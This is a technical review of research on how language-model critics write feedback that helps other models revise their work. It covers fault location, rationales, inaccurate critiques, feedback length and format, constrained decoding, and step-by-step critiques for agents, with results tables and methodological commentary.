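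A useful critique has to identify the first wrong step. If a solution copies a number incorrectly in step 2 and uses it in step 6, both steps give wrong values, but correcting only step 6 leaves the error in step 2.

The argument assumes a critic that is always right and an actor that guesses blindly. A language model can rule out most options, so the real saving is smaller. Critics can also get an error's location wrong, as Madaan and colleagues found in a third of the failed revisions they examined. An actor that trusts such a critique will change a step that was correct. We can't tell from the maths experiment how much the location contributes, because a step-by-step critique can also include a reason and a corrected calculation.

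### Specific and general reasons

A reason can explain this fault in particular, or state a lesson that applies to other cases too. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, compared the two. In their system, an agent first answers training questions with known answers. The same model then acts as critic, sees the right answer and writes a critique in three fields:

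- an assertion, which restates the right answer and judges the agent's answer
- a rationale, which explains why the right answer is right in this case
- a reflection, which draws a broader lesson for similar questions

The critique starts by asserting the right answer because critics sometimes argued for their own wrong view even after being shown it. Hassell and colleagues report that restating the answer first reduced this problem.

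The agent stores its critiques. When it gets a new question, it reads the five most similar old questions and their critiques. The experiment therefore measures how well a critique helps the agent answer later questions, rather than revise the original answer.

Hassell and colleagues tested the rationale and the reflection separately and together on seven tasks, including medical questions and predictions of which films or games a user would like. They did not test the assertion alone. The averages below are calculated from their results for each task.

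| Average accuracy (%) | Rationale only | Reflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.8 | 59.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.2 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

The rationale contributed most to the critique's benefit. Leaving it out lowered each model's score by 2 to 4 points compared with the full critique, while leaving out the reflection didn't lower scores on average. Hassell and colleagues still favour using both, partly because the combination was best on four of the seven tasks for GPT-5. That preference is reasonable for a strong model, but the averages don't show a benefit from adding the reflection.

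One example suggests why the general lesson adds so little. The question is whether taking a class of stomach medicines for a short time makes symptoms worse after the patient stops. The rationale is about these medicines specifically. The reflection is that people sometimes wrongly attribute rebound effects to treatments and that each class of medicine has its own profile, which hardly helps with the next medical question.

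Giving the agent reasons did help. Hassell and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent saw the same kind of examples with the right answers but no critiques. Across six models and seven tasks, accuracy was on average 4.1 points higher with critiques than without (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.0). The gains were smallest on the medical questions, which each depend on specific facts that other questions rarely share.

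The CriticGen experiment is the better evidence on revising the current output. Leaving reasons out of the critic's training did about as much harm as leaving out suggestions.

### Accuracy, completeness and a usable fix

A critique with all the right parts can still contain errors or miss faults. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, took good human-written critiques and made them worse in one respect at a time.

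Trained annotators with experience in fields such as film-making wrote the critiques. A model first drafted a description of one aspect of a video, such as the camera movement. An annotator wrote what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model used that critique to rewrite the description. If the result still had errors, the annotator revised the critique until the model produced a correct description from it. A second person then checked the critique and the description.

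Gemini 2.5 Pro then produced the damaged versions. Suppose the original critique states that a man is wearing black, not white:

- The inaccurate version states that he is wearing blue, not white. If the description had no faults, the damaged critique invents one.
- The incomplete version leaves out a correction that the description needs.
- The version without a fix states only that he is not wearing white.

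Cen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can process video, on each set of critiques and tested it on three tasks. The caption and critique scores measure how many short word sequences the model's text shares with a reference text. The comparison score measures how often the model rates the corrected description above the original draft, and guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Comparison (%) | Critique score |
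|---|---|---|---|
| Human, checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Damaged: no fix | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Damaged: incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Damaged: inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |

All three kinds of damage lowered all three scores. When Cen and colleagues trained the same model on captions alone, its caption score was 12.0, so training on the damaged critiques left it little better at writing captions. Even the human critiques helped much less before the second check.

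These results come from a model trained on the critiques, though, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an actor would revise a caption after reading a damaged critique. The critique score is also partly circular, because a model trained on damaged critiques will tend to write damaged critiques, which match the good ones less well.

All three kinds of damage do harm, but their ranking is less certain because their caption scores are within 1.3 points and some critiques were damaged more than others. Removing a correction can leave a critique empty if it was the only one, whereas changing one colour leaves the rest intact. Still, a wrong fix did more harm than a missing one, especially on the comparison task (47.1% against 67.2%), though the inaccurate set also contains invented faults, which may explain part of that difference. A critic that is sure of the fault but unsure of the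 fix should probably report only the fault.

A separate test by Hassell and colleagues gives more direct evidence that inaccurate critiques do harm. They gave the critic a wrong answer as if it were right, had it write a critique, and showed that critique to the actor. On a task of ordering items by several rules, GPT-5 scored 81.6% without critiques and 26.0% with the misleading ones. It scored 100% with truthful critiques, but the critic had been given the correct answer, so that figure doesn't predict performance in ordinary use.

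Lee and colleagues' experiment with half a checklist is direct evidence that an actor is unlikely to make up for what a critique misses.

Asking for several critiques can reduce the effect of inaccurate suggestions. Chang and colleagues sampled four critiques of the same sentence, had the actor revise the sentence using each one, and kept only the edits that appeared in at least three revisions. Precision rose from 47.62 with a single critique to 54.78, while recall fell from 42.22 to 39.98. This suggests that many of the bad edits came from advice that the critic didn't repeat across samples, though voting can't remove mistakes that the critic makes consistently.

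### What to leave alone

Most critiques list only what is wrong, so the actor has to infer that everything else is right. In grammar correction, models often fail to make that inference and rewrite phrases that had no errors. Qwen2-7B, the oldest actor that Chang and colleagues tested, had a precision of 3.94%, so about 24 of every 25 edits it made were wrong.

The critic looks for three problems in an attempted correction: an error the actor missed, an error it corrected badly, and a change to something that was already right. In the third case, the critic tells the actor to keep the original wording. In one example, the source sentence lacks the word "system" after "electronic registration of academic credentials". The actor missed this and instead reworded two correct phrases about fake credentials. The critique has three items, one to add the missing word and two to restore the original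 phrases.

With these critiques, Qwen2-7B's precision rose from 3.94 to 19.80 and its recall from 17.62 to 30.31. The advice on what to keep could have raised precision by preventing needless edits. But Chang and colleagues did not test critiques without that advice, and better advice on the real errors would also raise precision. The case for including advice on what to keep is therefore based more on the reasoning that revisions can break correct work than on a direct test.

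The critic can also undo its own advice over several rounds. In one sentence about core technologies and national security, it correctly flagged a missing phrase, but in later rounds it kept switching between two acceptable versions, roughly "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", and rejected whichever one the actor had used. Chang and colleagues suggest tracking previous revisions so that the system can detect such a cycle. A similar record could list the points the critic has already accepted. Keeping these records matters even more when an agent edits a skill it will reuse, since one careless change can affect many later tasks.

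### One unit for each fault

When an output has several faults, a critique written as one paragraph can make it hard to tell which reason belongs to which fix. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a critique into units, one for each fault. Each unit gives the fault's location, a description, a suggested revision, the type of criterion the output fails, and the fault's severity.

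For the median function, one unit could describe the fault with even-length lists and mark it as serious. A second could describe the crash on an empty list and mark it as minor, or leave the severity open if nobody has decided what the function should do in that case. The actor could then fix the first fault without resolving the second.

Separate units also let a system check a critique piece by piece. In Lan and colleagues' system, four models independently critique the same response. GPT-4 then sorts every unit into one of seven quality categories, discards or corrects the flawed ones, and merges the rest into a single critique. It can drop one model's wrong objection and keep that model's correct ones. This depends on GPT-4 judging the units well, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes. For the examples used to train a reward model, they also check GPT-4's ratings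 against the revisions that the critiques produce. Four smaller models revise the response using each of two competing critiques, and the pair stays in the data only if the critique that GPT-4 rated higher also leads to better revisions.

The units have no field for what the actor should leave unchanged, but their severity ratings offer a simple way to decide which faults to send first when a critique has more than the actor can handle at once.

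## Format and length of feedback

The same critique can be short or long, and can be written as a paragraph or as labelled fields. To measure whether this matters, an experiment has to change the length or format while keeping the content the same. Liu and colleagues tried to do this with translation.

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences from UK Parliament records and 1,000 German sentences from Bundestag records. Seven openly available models, with about 7 to 27 billion parameters, translated the English sentences into German, Spanish and Chinese, and the German ones into English, Spanish and Chinese. The same seven models acted as critics and scored every translation from 0 to 100. The researchers then sampled 29,400 critiques, 100 for each combination of actor (the translating model), critic and translation direction. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrote each critique in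 several ways, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The actor revised the same first translation after reading each version.

In one German passage about heart disease as a cause of death, the actor translated "als alles andere zusammen" ("than all others combined") as "more than any other single factor". It also wrote that heart disease is "almost preventable in everyone", where the German means that it is preventable for almost everyone. The critic gave the translation 75 out of 100.

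The brief version of this critique gives the score, lists the two inaccurate meanings and recommends revising those phrases. The detailed version adds that the opening is correct, quotes the German phrase next to the wrong translation, explains how each error changes the meaning, and justifies the score. The brief version quotes only the correct wording, so the actor has to work out which phrases in its draft to replace.

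The scores below come from xCOMET, an automatic metric that estimates quality from the source sentence and the translation. The first two rows are averages over the full set of translations and critiques, and the others over the 29,400 rewritten critiques.

| What the actor read | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original translation) | 83.46 |
| Critique in the critic's own words | 82.13 |
| Brief version | 83.30 |
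| Detailed version | 80.67 |
| Labelled fields | 83.69 |
| One free-text paragraph | 83.43 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |

Translations revised with brief feedback scored 2.63 points higher than those revised with detailed feedback, and they scored higher in all 42 combinations of actor and translation direction. However, they scored about the same as the unrevised first drafts, not higher, so brief feedback only limited the damage from revising. The no-feedback control suggests that the actors might have done slightly better with a second pass and no critique.

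Weak critiques may be part of the reason. The critic's prompt specified only a score, so the critique was whatever explanation the model happened to add. The quality of the first drafts also mattered, as expected from the break-even calculation. When the critiques kept their original wording, German-to-Chinese translations, which started out poor, gained 3.29 points on average, while English-to-Spanish translations lost 5.01. The score of Gemma3-27B, the model with the best first drafts, fell from 85.60 to 83.41.

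### Is it the length?

On average, the brief versions had 45% as many characters as the original critiques, while the detailed versions were about as long as the originals. The experiment has no brief and detailed versions of equal length, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra detail. Within each version, longer critiques scored about the same as shorter ones, which is evidence against length as the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may give the actor more things to change, or that brief feedback may resemble the short instructions in models' training data. They did not test either explanation.

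The case for brevity is also less clear because the free-text paragraph scored as well as the brief version, though its prompt did not ask for a shorter critique. The clearer finding is that the detailed version did badly, and the rewriting itself may explain part of that. When GPT-OSS-20B rewrote critiques in nearly the same words, the score fell by 1.87 points compared with the original wording, which is more than the gap between the detailed version and the critic's own words.

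The comparison between brief and detailed feedback is fairer because both went through the same rewriting. To avoid rewriting, Liu and colleagues also asked the critics to write brief or detailed feedback directly. Across 5,400 examples, brief feedback was still ahead, but by 1.15 points, less than half the original gap. The critics may also have reached different judgments under these two prompts.

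Brief feedback did not consistently beat the critic's own wording, though. In a smaller test with three actors and two directions, it scored about 79.4 after one round, compared with 81.9 for the original wording. After a second round the two were nearly level, at 78.5 and 78.8. These results give agent designers reason to be wary of adding a step that shortens existing critiques. Asking the critic for a brief critique from the start seems safer.

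### Labelled fields and tone

Labelled fields scored only 0.26 points higher than the free-text paragraph. On xCOMET they scored 1.56 points higher than the critic's own words, but the two were practically equal on a second automatic metric, MetricX-24. The advantage of brief over detailed feedback also held on MetricX-24. These results suggest that an actor can use the same message about equally well whether it is written as labelled fields or as a paragraph.

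The results for tone are harder to interpret because the rewrites sometimes changed the content of the critique as well as its tone. In a check of 84 rewrites, model judges found that 81 kept the main issue and 81 kept the recommendation, but only 70 met the strictest standard for preserving the critique. Negative rewrites did worst, with 7 of 12 meeting that standard. In one case, the critic had given a translation 95 out of 100 with a small remark on style, and the rewrite made the whole assessment sound unfavourable.

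No human readers rated the revisions, and both metrics are trained models. The experiments covered only translation between widely used languages, so the results may not apply to tasks such as repairing code, where an actor may need the details to understand a fault.

By contrast, *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found that longer feedback went with better revisions of web pages. For a critic trained to give feedback that leads to better pages, the average quality score of the revised pages rose from 38.5 for its shortest critiques to 54.0 for its longest. The pattern was weaker or less regular for critics with other training objectives. Critique length was not randomly assigned, so these results do not show that longer critiques caused the improvement.

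### One edit or a list

A critique can also be long because it asks for more changes. *Setting The Table with Intent* (Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares critiques that request one change with critiques that request many. The task is to choose the columns of a table that compares research papers. GPT-4o proposes columns based on the papers' titles and abstracts and the question the table should answer, then criticises and revises its proposal. The score measures how well the resulting columns match those chosen by the researchers who made the original table.

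Padmakumar and colleagues tried several kinds of critique, including paragraphs that listed every fault, series of columns to add, remove or modify, and sets of general rules. All scored lower than a critique that asked for one edit to fix the largest problem. They give no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how much the number of edits mattered.

They also report that larger edits did better when the critic could see the researchers' columns and worse when it couldn't. This suggests that a long list does harm when many of its items are wrong. Suppose each right edit raises the score by g, each wrong edit lowers it by h, and a share p of the suggested edits are right. Another edit helps on average only if pg > (1 − p)h, or p > h/(g + h). This threshold is one half when right and wrong edits matter equally. If the critic lists the faults it is surest of first, p will usually fall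 further down the list, and the critic should stop once p drops below the threshold. When the critic can see the researchers' columns, p is close to 1, so a longer list is better.

Even the single edit did not beat leaving the proposal alone, as the table shows.

| What changed the columns | Match with the researchers' columns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2666 |
| One self-critique | 0.2627 |
| One self-critique, with example critiques in the prompt | 0.2533 |
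| One critique from a critic that saw the researchers' columns | 0.3067 |
| A small trained model that adds one column | 0.2792 |

One of the researchers read 25 of the self-critiques to find out why they failed. Six were too general to be useful, five contained faulty reasoning and five contained factual errors. One self-critique recommended adding a column on the challenges of using smart sensors in buildings, but the proposal already had a column on deployment challenges whose definition mentioned smart sensors.

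The small model that adds a column did better, although it writes no critique and can make only that one kind of edit. Padmakumar and colleagues removed one column at random from each of about 21,000 published tables and trained the model to restore it. A companion model that removes a column raised the score less, to 0.2736. These results support small edits, although the training could also explain the improvement.

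### Constrained decoding and structure snowballing

Labelled fields in a critique made little difference to how an actor used it. They may have more effect on the critic that fills them in, particularly if software enforces the format while the critic is writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. An allowed token with probability p gets the new probability p/Z, where Z is the total original probability of all allowed tokens.

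Suppose a critic has to choose between the labels "wrong source" and "wrong format", but it gives 80% probability to starting an ordinary sentence, 6% to "wrong source" and 14% to "wrong format". Constrained decoding blocks the sentence and rescales the probabilities of the two labels to 30% and 70%. This guarantees a valid label but adds no information about which label is right.

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether constrained decoding could improve self-critique. Qwen3-8B answered questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection and tried again, as in Reflexion, for up to five attempts. The system checked answers against the known ones, so the reflection only had to explain the failure.

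In the comparison version, the model wrote its reflection as free text. In the other version, constrained decoding forced the reflection into two fields, an error type and a correction rule. The error type had to be one of five:

- the model looked in the wrong paragraph
- it missed the link between two facts
- it invented a fact
- it drew a faulty conclusion from the right facts
- it reached the right conclusion but gave it in the wrong format

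The critic had to name only the first serious error in the attempt.

On 100 questions, accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the two fields. With the fields, the agent failed 23 questions that it had solved with free text, and solved 11 that it had failed. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Zhou had chosen 55 of the questions because the free-text version solved them after at least one failure, and the other 45 because it never solved them. Luck in that selection could favour the free-text version.

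The critic filled in the fields in the correct format, but 96 of its 100 first diagnoses were "wrong format". On 58 questions, it repeated this diagnosis until the attempts ran out. Zhou calls this pattern structure snowballing, after "hallucination snowballing", in which a model invents further false claims to justify an early mistake. In structure snowballing, the model keeps correcting the form of its answer while the underlying error remains.

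Sometimes the diagnosis was right. One question asked over how many centuries people had built a certain dwelling. The model answered "Three", and the system rejected this because the expected answer was "three centuries". In the free-text version, the model noted that its answer was correct but worded differently from the question, then gave the same answer again. In the version with fields, the correction rule gave the exact answer, "Three centuries", and the next attempt succeeded. The rule was more useful than the free-text note because the model could copy its fix.

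Another example is weaker evidence than Zhou suggests. The question was whether the band Lawson or American Music Club has more members, and the right answer was Lawson. The critic first blamed the format, then diagnosed a failure to find the right information. The actor succeeded on the next attempt, which Zhou credits to the deeper diagnosis. But the correction rule wrongly identified American Music Club as the band that probably had more members. The actor reread the paragraphs and answered "Lawson" despite this advice.

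Zhou's explanation is that following strict format rules leaves an 8-billion-parameter model with too little capacity to find deeper errors. The version with fields used about 40% more reasoning tokens on questions that only the free-text version solved than on questions that both versions solved. This fits the explanation, but a model that keeps failing would use more tokens anyway because it makes more attempts.

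The grading is another possible cause. It rejected some correct answers for their wording, so "wrong format" was sometimes the right label, and Zhou considers this the main reason that label was so common. The experiment also included no prompt that asked for the two fields without enforcing them, so the drop could come from the enforcement, the choice of five labels, or the loss of a longer explanation.

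### Asking for a format or enforcing it

Studies of ordinary question answering have separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked six open-weight models to answer maths, science and logic questions in formats such as JSON and XML, which mark each field so that a program can read it. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered it by a further 1.6 points.

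*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON barely lowered scores, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they may disagree only because the effect varies a lot between models. They roughly agree on Qwen3-8B, the model in Zhou's experiment, which lost about 2 points on average from enforcement in *The Format Tax*. Enforcement alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 12-point drop, though neither study measured the quality of critiques.

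The number of required fields may matter more than the syntax. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could write freely, and 51% when it had to produce valid JSON with no prescribed fields. The score fell to 34% when the prompt specified a long list of fields. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes the second drop to redundant required fields. A critique form with many required fields could have the same problem.

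*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that enforcement should never hurt when a model has finished reasoning and only has to write its answer, provided the format allows the right answer. In that case, constrained decoding divides the probability of each token in the right answer by a number no greater than 1, so the probability of the whole answer can only stay the same or rise. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, enforcement raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the prompt and the prior reasoning were the same.

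This proof doesn't cover a critic that reasons inside the fields. Restricting the reasoning can block good lines of thought as well as bad ones, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it could help or hurt. They also count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't read it, so some of the benefit comes from making answers readable.

### Does a forced format reveal a better judgment?

If a forced format raises accuracy, the model may already have made the right judgment but failed to express it usably, or its output may have contained no usable judgment at all. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in a simpler setting, where a model reads a request and either names one of ten tools or answers "None".

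The experiment used 200 requests twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, handled the requests in English and Korean, which makes six combinations. Each model worked under three conditions:

- it could write freely, up to 256 tokens
- the software stopped it at the end of the first line
- the software stopped it there and also allowed only the ten tool names and "None"

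The experiment includes a condition with only the stop because enforcing a format also controls where an answer ends. Comparing free writing with full enforcement can't separate the two effects. For the smallest model in Korean, on requests that no tool could handle, the stop lowered accuracy by 20.0 points and restricting the answers raised it by 19.5, so the total change was only half a point.

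When there was a right tool to choose, full enforcement raised accuracy over free writing by 10 to 63 points in all six combinations. When there was none, accuracy changed by −29.5 to +1.5 points, with a clear drop in four of the six. The two smaller models named a tool more often even though they could still answer "None".

Lee then looked at the 698 cases where restricting the answers had turned a wrong response into a correct "None". In 545 of these cases, the earlier response contained no readable answer. None of the 698 earlier responses contained a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected because of how it was written. Lee concludes that the restriction repairs the model's output but doesn't improve its judgment.

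That conclusion is mostly fair. In the other 153 cases, the model had given a readable wrong answer, so the restriction did improve some decisions. But it turned more correct refusals into errors than it fixed, since accuracy on these requests fell by an average of 8 points compared with the stop alone. An unreadable response also doesn't show what the model would have chosen, so the count can't rule out that the model would have chosen correctly.

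These were very small models choosing tools, so applying the result to critics is speculative. If it carries over, a critic that has to pick from a list of faults might name a fault in a correct output even when "no fault" is an option. This would raise f, the rate at which the critic flags correct outputs. A designer can test for this by giving the critic outputs known to be correct.

### When to use a fixed layout

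A fixed layout is most useful when a program has to parse the critique, for instance to stop once every item passes or to keep only the edits that several critiques share. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) describes a system that requires a short summary in each critique, so that a program can extract the summary and pass only that to the actor. This requirement made more critiques fail for not matching the format, which the researchers accepted in exchange for cleaner feedback. Constrained decoding would prevent most of those failures. If only another model reads the critique, the translation results give little reason to require labelled fields.

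When a program does need the fields, the critic should probably reason in free text first and fill them in afterwards. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that this recovers most of the accuracy lost to formatting. Asking Qwen3-32B to write directly in LaTeX, a document format, lowered the quality of its writing by 6.8 points, while letting it write freely and then convert the text lowered it by only 0.5. None of the studies here tested this two-step method on critiques, but the first step protects the reasoning a critic needs to find faults.

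Newer models may not need the extra step. In the same study, asking for a format lowered scores little or not at all for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing the format had less predictable effects. GPT-5.4 nano scored 2 points higher on maths with enforced JSON, but 59 points lower with enforced XML. Anyone who plans to enforce a format should test it on the exact model they will use, even a recent one.

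Enforcing a format can also stop a critic from gathering evidence. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a JSON format forbids, at every position, the special tag a model may use to call a tool. According to Lee, every open-weight model in that study went from always calling its tools to never calling them under enforcement. If a critic has to run a program's tests before it comments, the software should enforce the format only on the final critique.

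## Critiques of each action an agent takes

Most of the critics described so far comment on a finished output, such as a translation or a program. But an agent in an online shop or a simulated laboratory takes a series of actions, and one bad action can spoil the ones that follow. A critic can comment on each action before the agent carries it out. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system, Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), in *The Lighthouse of Language*.

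CGI chooses each action in four steps:

1. The actor reads the task and the history so far, and proposes five candidate actions.
2. The critic writes a separate critique of each candidate.
3. The actor reads the critiques and writes a final action, which can be one of the five or a new one.
4. The environment carries out the final action and returns what the agent observes next.

Every critique follows the same template. The critic discusses the candidate action's contribution (whether it helps complete the task), feasibility (whether the rules allow it) and efficiency (whether it avoids unnecessary steps). It then grades the action as excellent, good, neutral, poor or very poor, and suggests a revision. The template doesn't need a field for the fault's location because each critique covers a single action.

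In one example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, the agent has to measure the temperature of an unknown substance near the bathroom. The agent is in the kitchen, where it can see a thermometer and a door to the bathroom. One of its candidate actions is to go to the bathroom to get close to the substance. The critique is that the agent has skipped picking up the thermometer and should do that first. The actor then picks up the thermometer.

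Going to the bathroom is an allowed action, and the agent will have to do it eventually. A critic that checked only feasibility would have approved it. The error is in the order of the actions, which the critic can detect only by accounting for what the agent will need later.

### How CGI trains the critic and the actor

GPT-4o wrote the critiques used to train the critic. Its prompt contained an expert's full path through the task and an instruction to use it as a guide without mentioning it. The actor revised its actions using these critiques, and Yang and colleagues kept only the critiques from runs that completed the task. This left about 14,000 critiques for ScienceWorld, 10,000 for WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 8,000 for TextCraft (a text game about crafting Minecraft items). The team then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to write such critiques without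 seeing the path.

The actor is also Llama-3-8B. It attempts the training tasks with the critic's help, and the successful runs supply two kinds of training data: full sequences of actions, and pairs of a critique and the action the actor took after reading it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the actor on both, together with expert runs and general conversations. They repeated this for three rounds, each time collecting new runs with the latest actor but starting the fine-tuning from the original model.

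### Results with and without a trained critic

The table shows results for two actors before this three-round training: the original Llama-3-8B and the same model fine-tuned on expert runs. The WebShop and ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the TextCraft figures are success rates.

| Actor and feedback | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no critique | 13.49 | 14.48 | 10.00 | 12.65 |
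| Original, self-critique | 1.50 | 10.06 | 19.00 | 10.19 |
| Original, numerical scorer | 30.41 | 19.52 | 21.00 | 23.64 |
| Original, GPT-4o as critic | 17.78 | 33.06 | 46.00 | 32.28 |
| Original, trained critic | 56.80 | 68.51 | 59.00 | 61.44 |
| Fine-tuned, no critique | 76.12 | 32.85 | 46.00 | 51.66 |
| Fine-tuned, self-critique | 50.18 | 31.22 | 21.00 | 34.13 |
| Fine-tuned, numerical scorer | 73.97 | 38.26 | 56.00 | 56.08 |
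| Fine-tuned, GPT-4o as critic | 55.65 | 48.48 | 58.00 | 54.04 |
| Fine-tuned, trained critic | 74.68 | 55.94 | 56.00 | 62.21 |

With the original actor, the trained critic raised the average score by 48.79 points and the numerical scorer by 10.99. The text of Yang and colleagues' paper gives smaller gains of 42.89 and 5.09, which imply a starting score of 18.55, but their table lists 12.65.

The experiments don't include a control in which the actor reconsiders its five candidates without any critique. The closest comparison is self-critique, which adds a similar amount of computation but lowered the average. The extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the trained critic's gain.

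A bigger concern is that Yang and colleagues may have trained the system on some of its test tasks. They report that 350 training tasks came "from the ScienceWorld test set", and they evaluated the system on 200 ScienceWorld test tasks without reporting a check for overlap. "Test set" could also be a slip in the wording. The gains on WebShop and TextCraft were 43 and 49 points, so overlap in ScienceWorld can't explain the whole result, but the ScienceWorld figures deserve less trust.

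These scores also come from 2024 models. GPT-4o, acting without a critic, averaged only 45.46 on the same tasks. A stronger actor would start with a higher score, leaving less room for improvement.

### Why self-critique failed

Yang and colleagues suggest that self-critique failed because an untrained model's critiques lack accuracy and structure. But they report that the self-critic and GPT-4o used the same critique template as the trained critic, so the template alone can't explain the difference. The untrained Llama model may have filled in the template badly, but they don't report how often. GPT-4o should have followed the template easily, yet it scored 29 points below the trained critic.

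Accuracy is a better explanation, and it probably came from the expert paths. The two critique prompts in the appendix are nearly identical, but only one includes the path. GPT-4o had the path when it wrote the training critiques but not when Yang and colleagues tested it as a critic. The small critic therefore learned from a GPT-4o that had more information than the one it beat. It also trained on thousands of critiques from the same three environments, all from successful runs. To measure how much the paths mattered, we would need a critic trained on critiques that GPT-4o wrote without them.

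Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, but their agents received critiques only during training. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action in a smaller model's runs as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. For each wrong action, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action, and the smaller model learned to produce both.

They varied two kinds of help for the expert model. One was a detailed prompt describing the kinds of mistakes to look for, such as changing the wrong booking or skipping a check that company policy requires. The other was information the agent never saw, including the correct actions and the evaluation criteria. The table gives the success rate after training, averaged over three small models.

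| Expert's prompt | With hidden task information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| Minimal | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The hidden information added 6 to 7.5 points, while the detailed prompt added 1 to 3. The three models averaged 38.2% before training, so even the critiques written without either had some value.

Gemma 4 31B also improved when it learned from critiques of its own runs, from 65.1% to 69.4% on the customer service tasks and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. It had the hidden information only when it wrote the critiques. This suggests that a model can usefully criticise itself if it is given information it lacked when it acted.

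### Where a critic can get its information

An expert's path is available for training tasks but not for new ones. Several later critics gather information from the environment instead. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) inspects the live state of an app with read-only tools. It then writes its critique under set headings and adds a corrected next step only if it judges the agent's work wrong. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a critic for data science agents can run code to check the agent's work. For each problem, it gives the criterion, what is wrong (with the measured numbers) and a suggested action.

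Other templates rely more on the critic's own reasoning. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic predicts what will happen after an action, then uses that prediction to judge whether the action was the best one. In the thermometer example, the critic might predict that the agent will reach the substance with nothing to measure it. The template in *ProCeedRL* (2026) is closer to CGI's. The critic gives a score from 0 to 10 and an analysis, and can also suggest a better action from the allowed list.

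A critic can also learn without expert paths. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, rewarded a 4-billion-parameter critic when the agent it advised succeeded. The agents had to answer questions by combining facts from several supplied passages, and they decided when to ask for advice. The researchers also tested Kimi K3, a much larger model, as a critic without this training.

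| Actor | No critic | Untrained Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |

As the break-even calculation predicts, Kimi K3 as critic helped the two actors that started lowest and harmed the two that started highest, including itself. Self-critique during a task could therefore still do harm, even with a capable 2026 model. However, the untrained critic did help a stronger actor on a set of retail customer service tasks, where it raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.3% to 59.7%.

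### Critiques compared with numerical scores

DGAP, the numerical scorer in CGI's results, learned to rate how closely an action matches what an expert would do. The trained critic also learned from expert behaviour, but it helped the original actor far more. Yang and colleagues conclude that feedback in words is more effective than a number.

A score can only rank the five candidates, while a critique can propose a better action when none of them is good. This would explain why the trained critic's advantage was much larger with the original actor (37.8 points) than with the fine-tuned one (6.1 points), whose candidates were already better. Nearly all of the advantage with the fine-tuned actor came from ScienceWorld. The two methods were within a point of each other on WebShop and tied on TextCraft.

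The comparison still doesn't show that words are better than scores in general. The trained critic's template includes a suggested action, which the scorer can't provide, and no version of CGI omits that field. The actor may have gained mostly by copying the suggestions. When GPT-4o wrote the critiques without expert paths, the fine-tuned actor did slightly worse than with the scorer (54.04 against 56.08). Polezhaev and colleagues say their results don't establish that words are better than scores either, because a fair test would have to match the computation and the way the agent uses the feedback.

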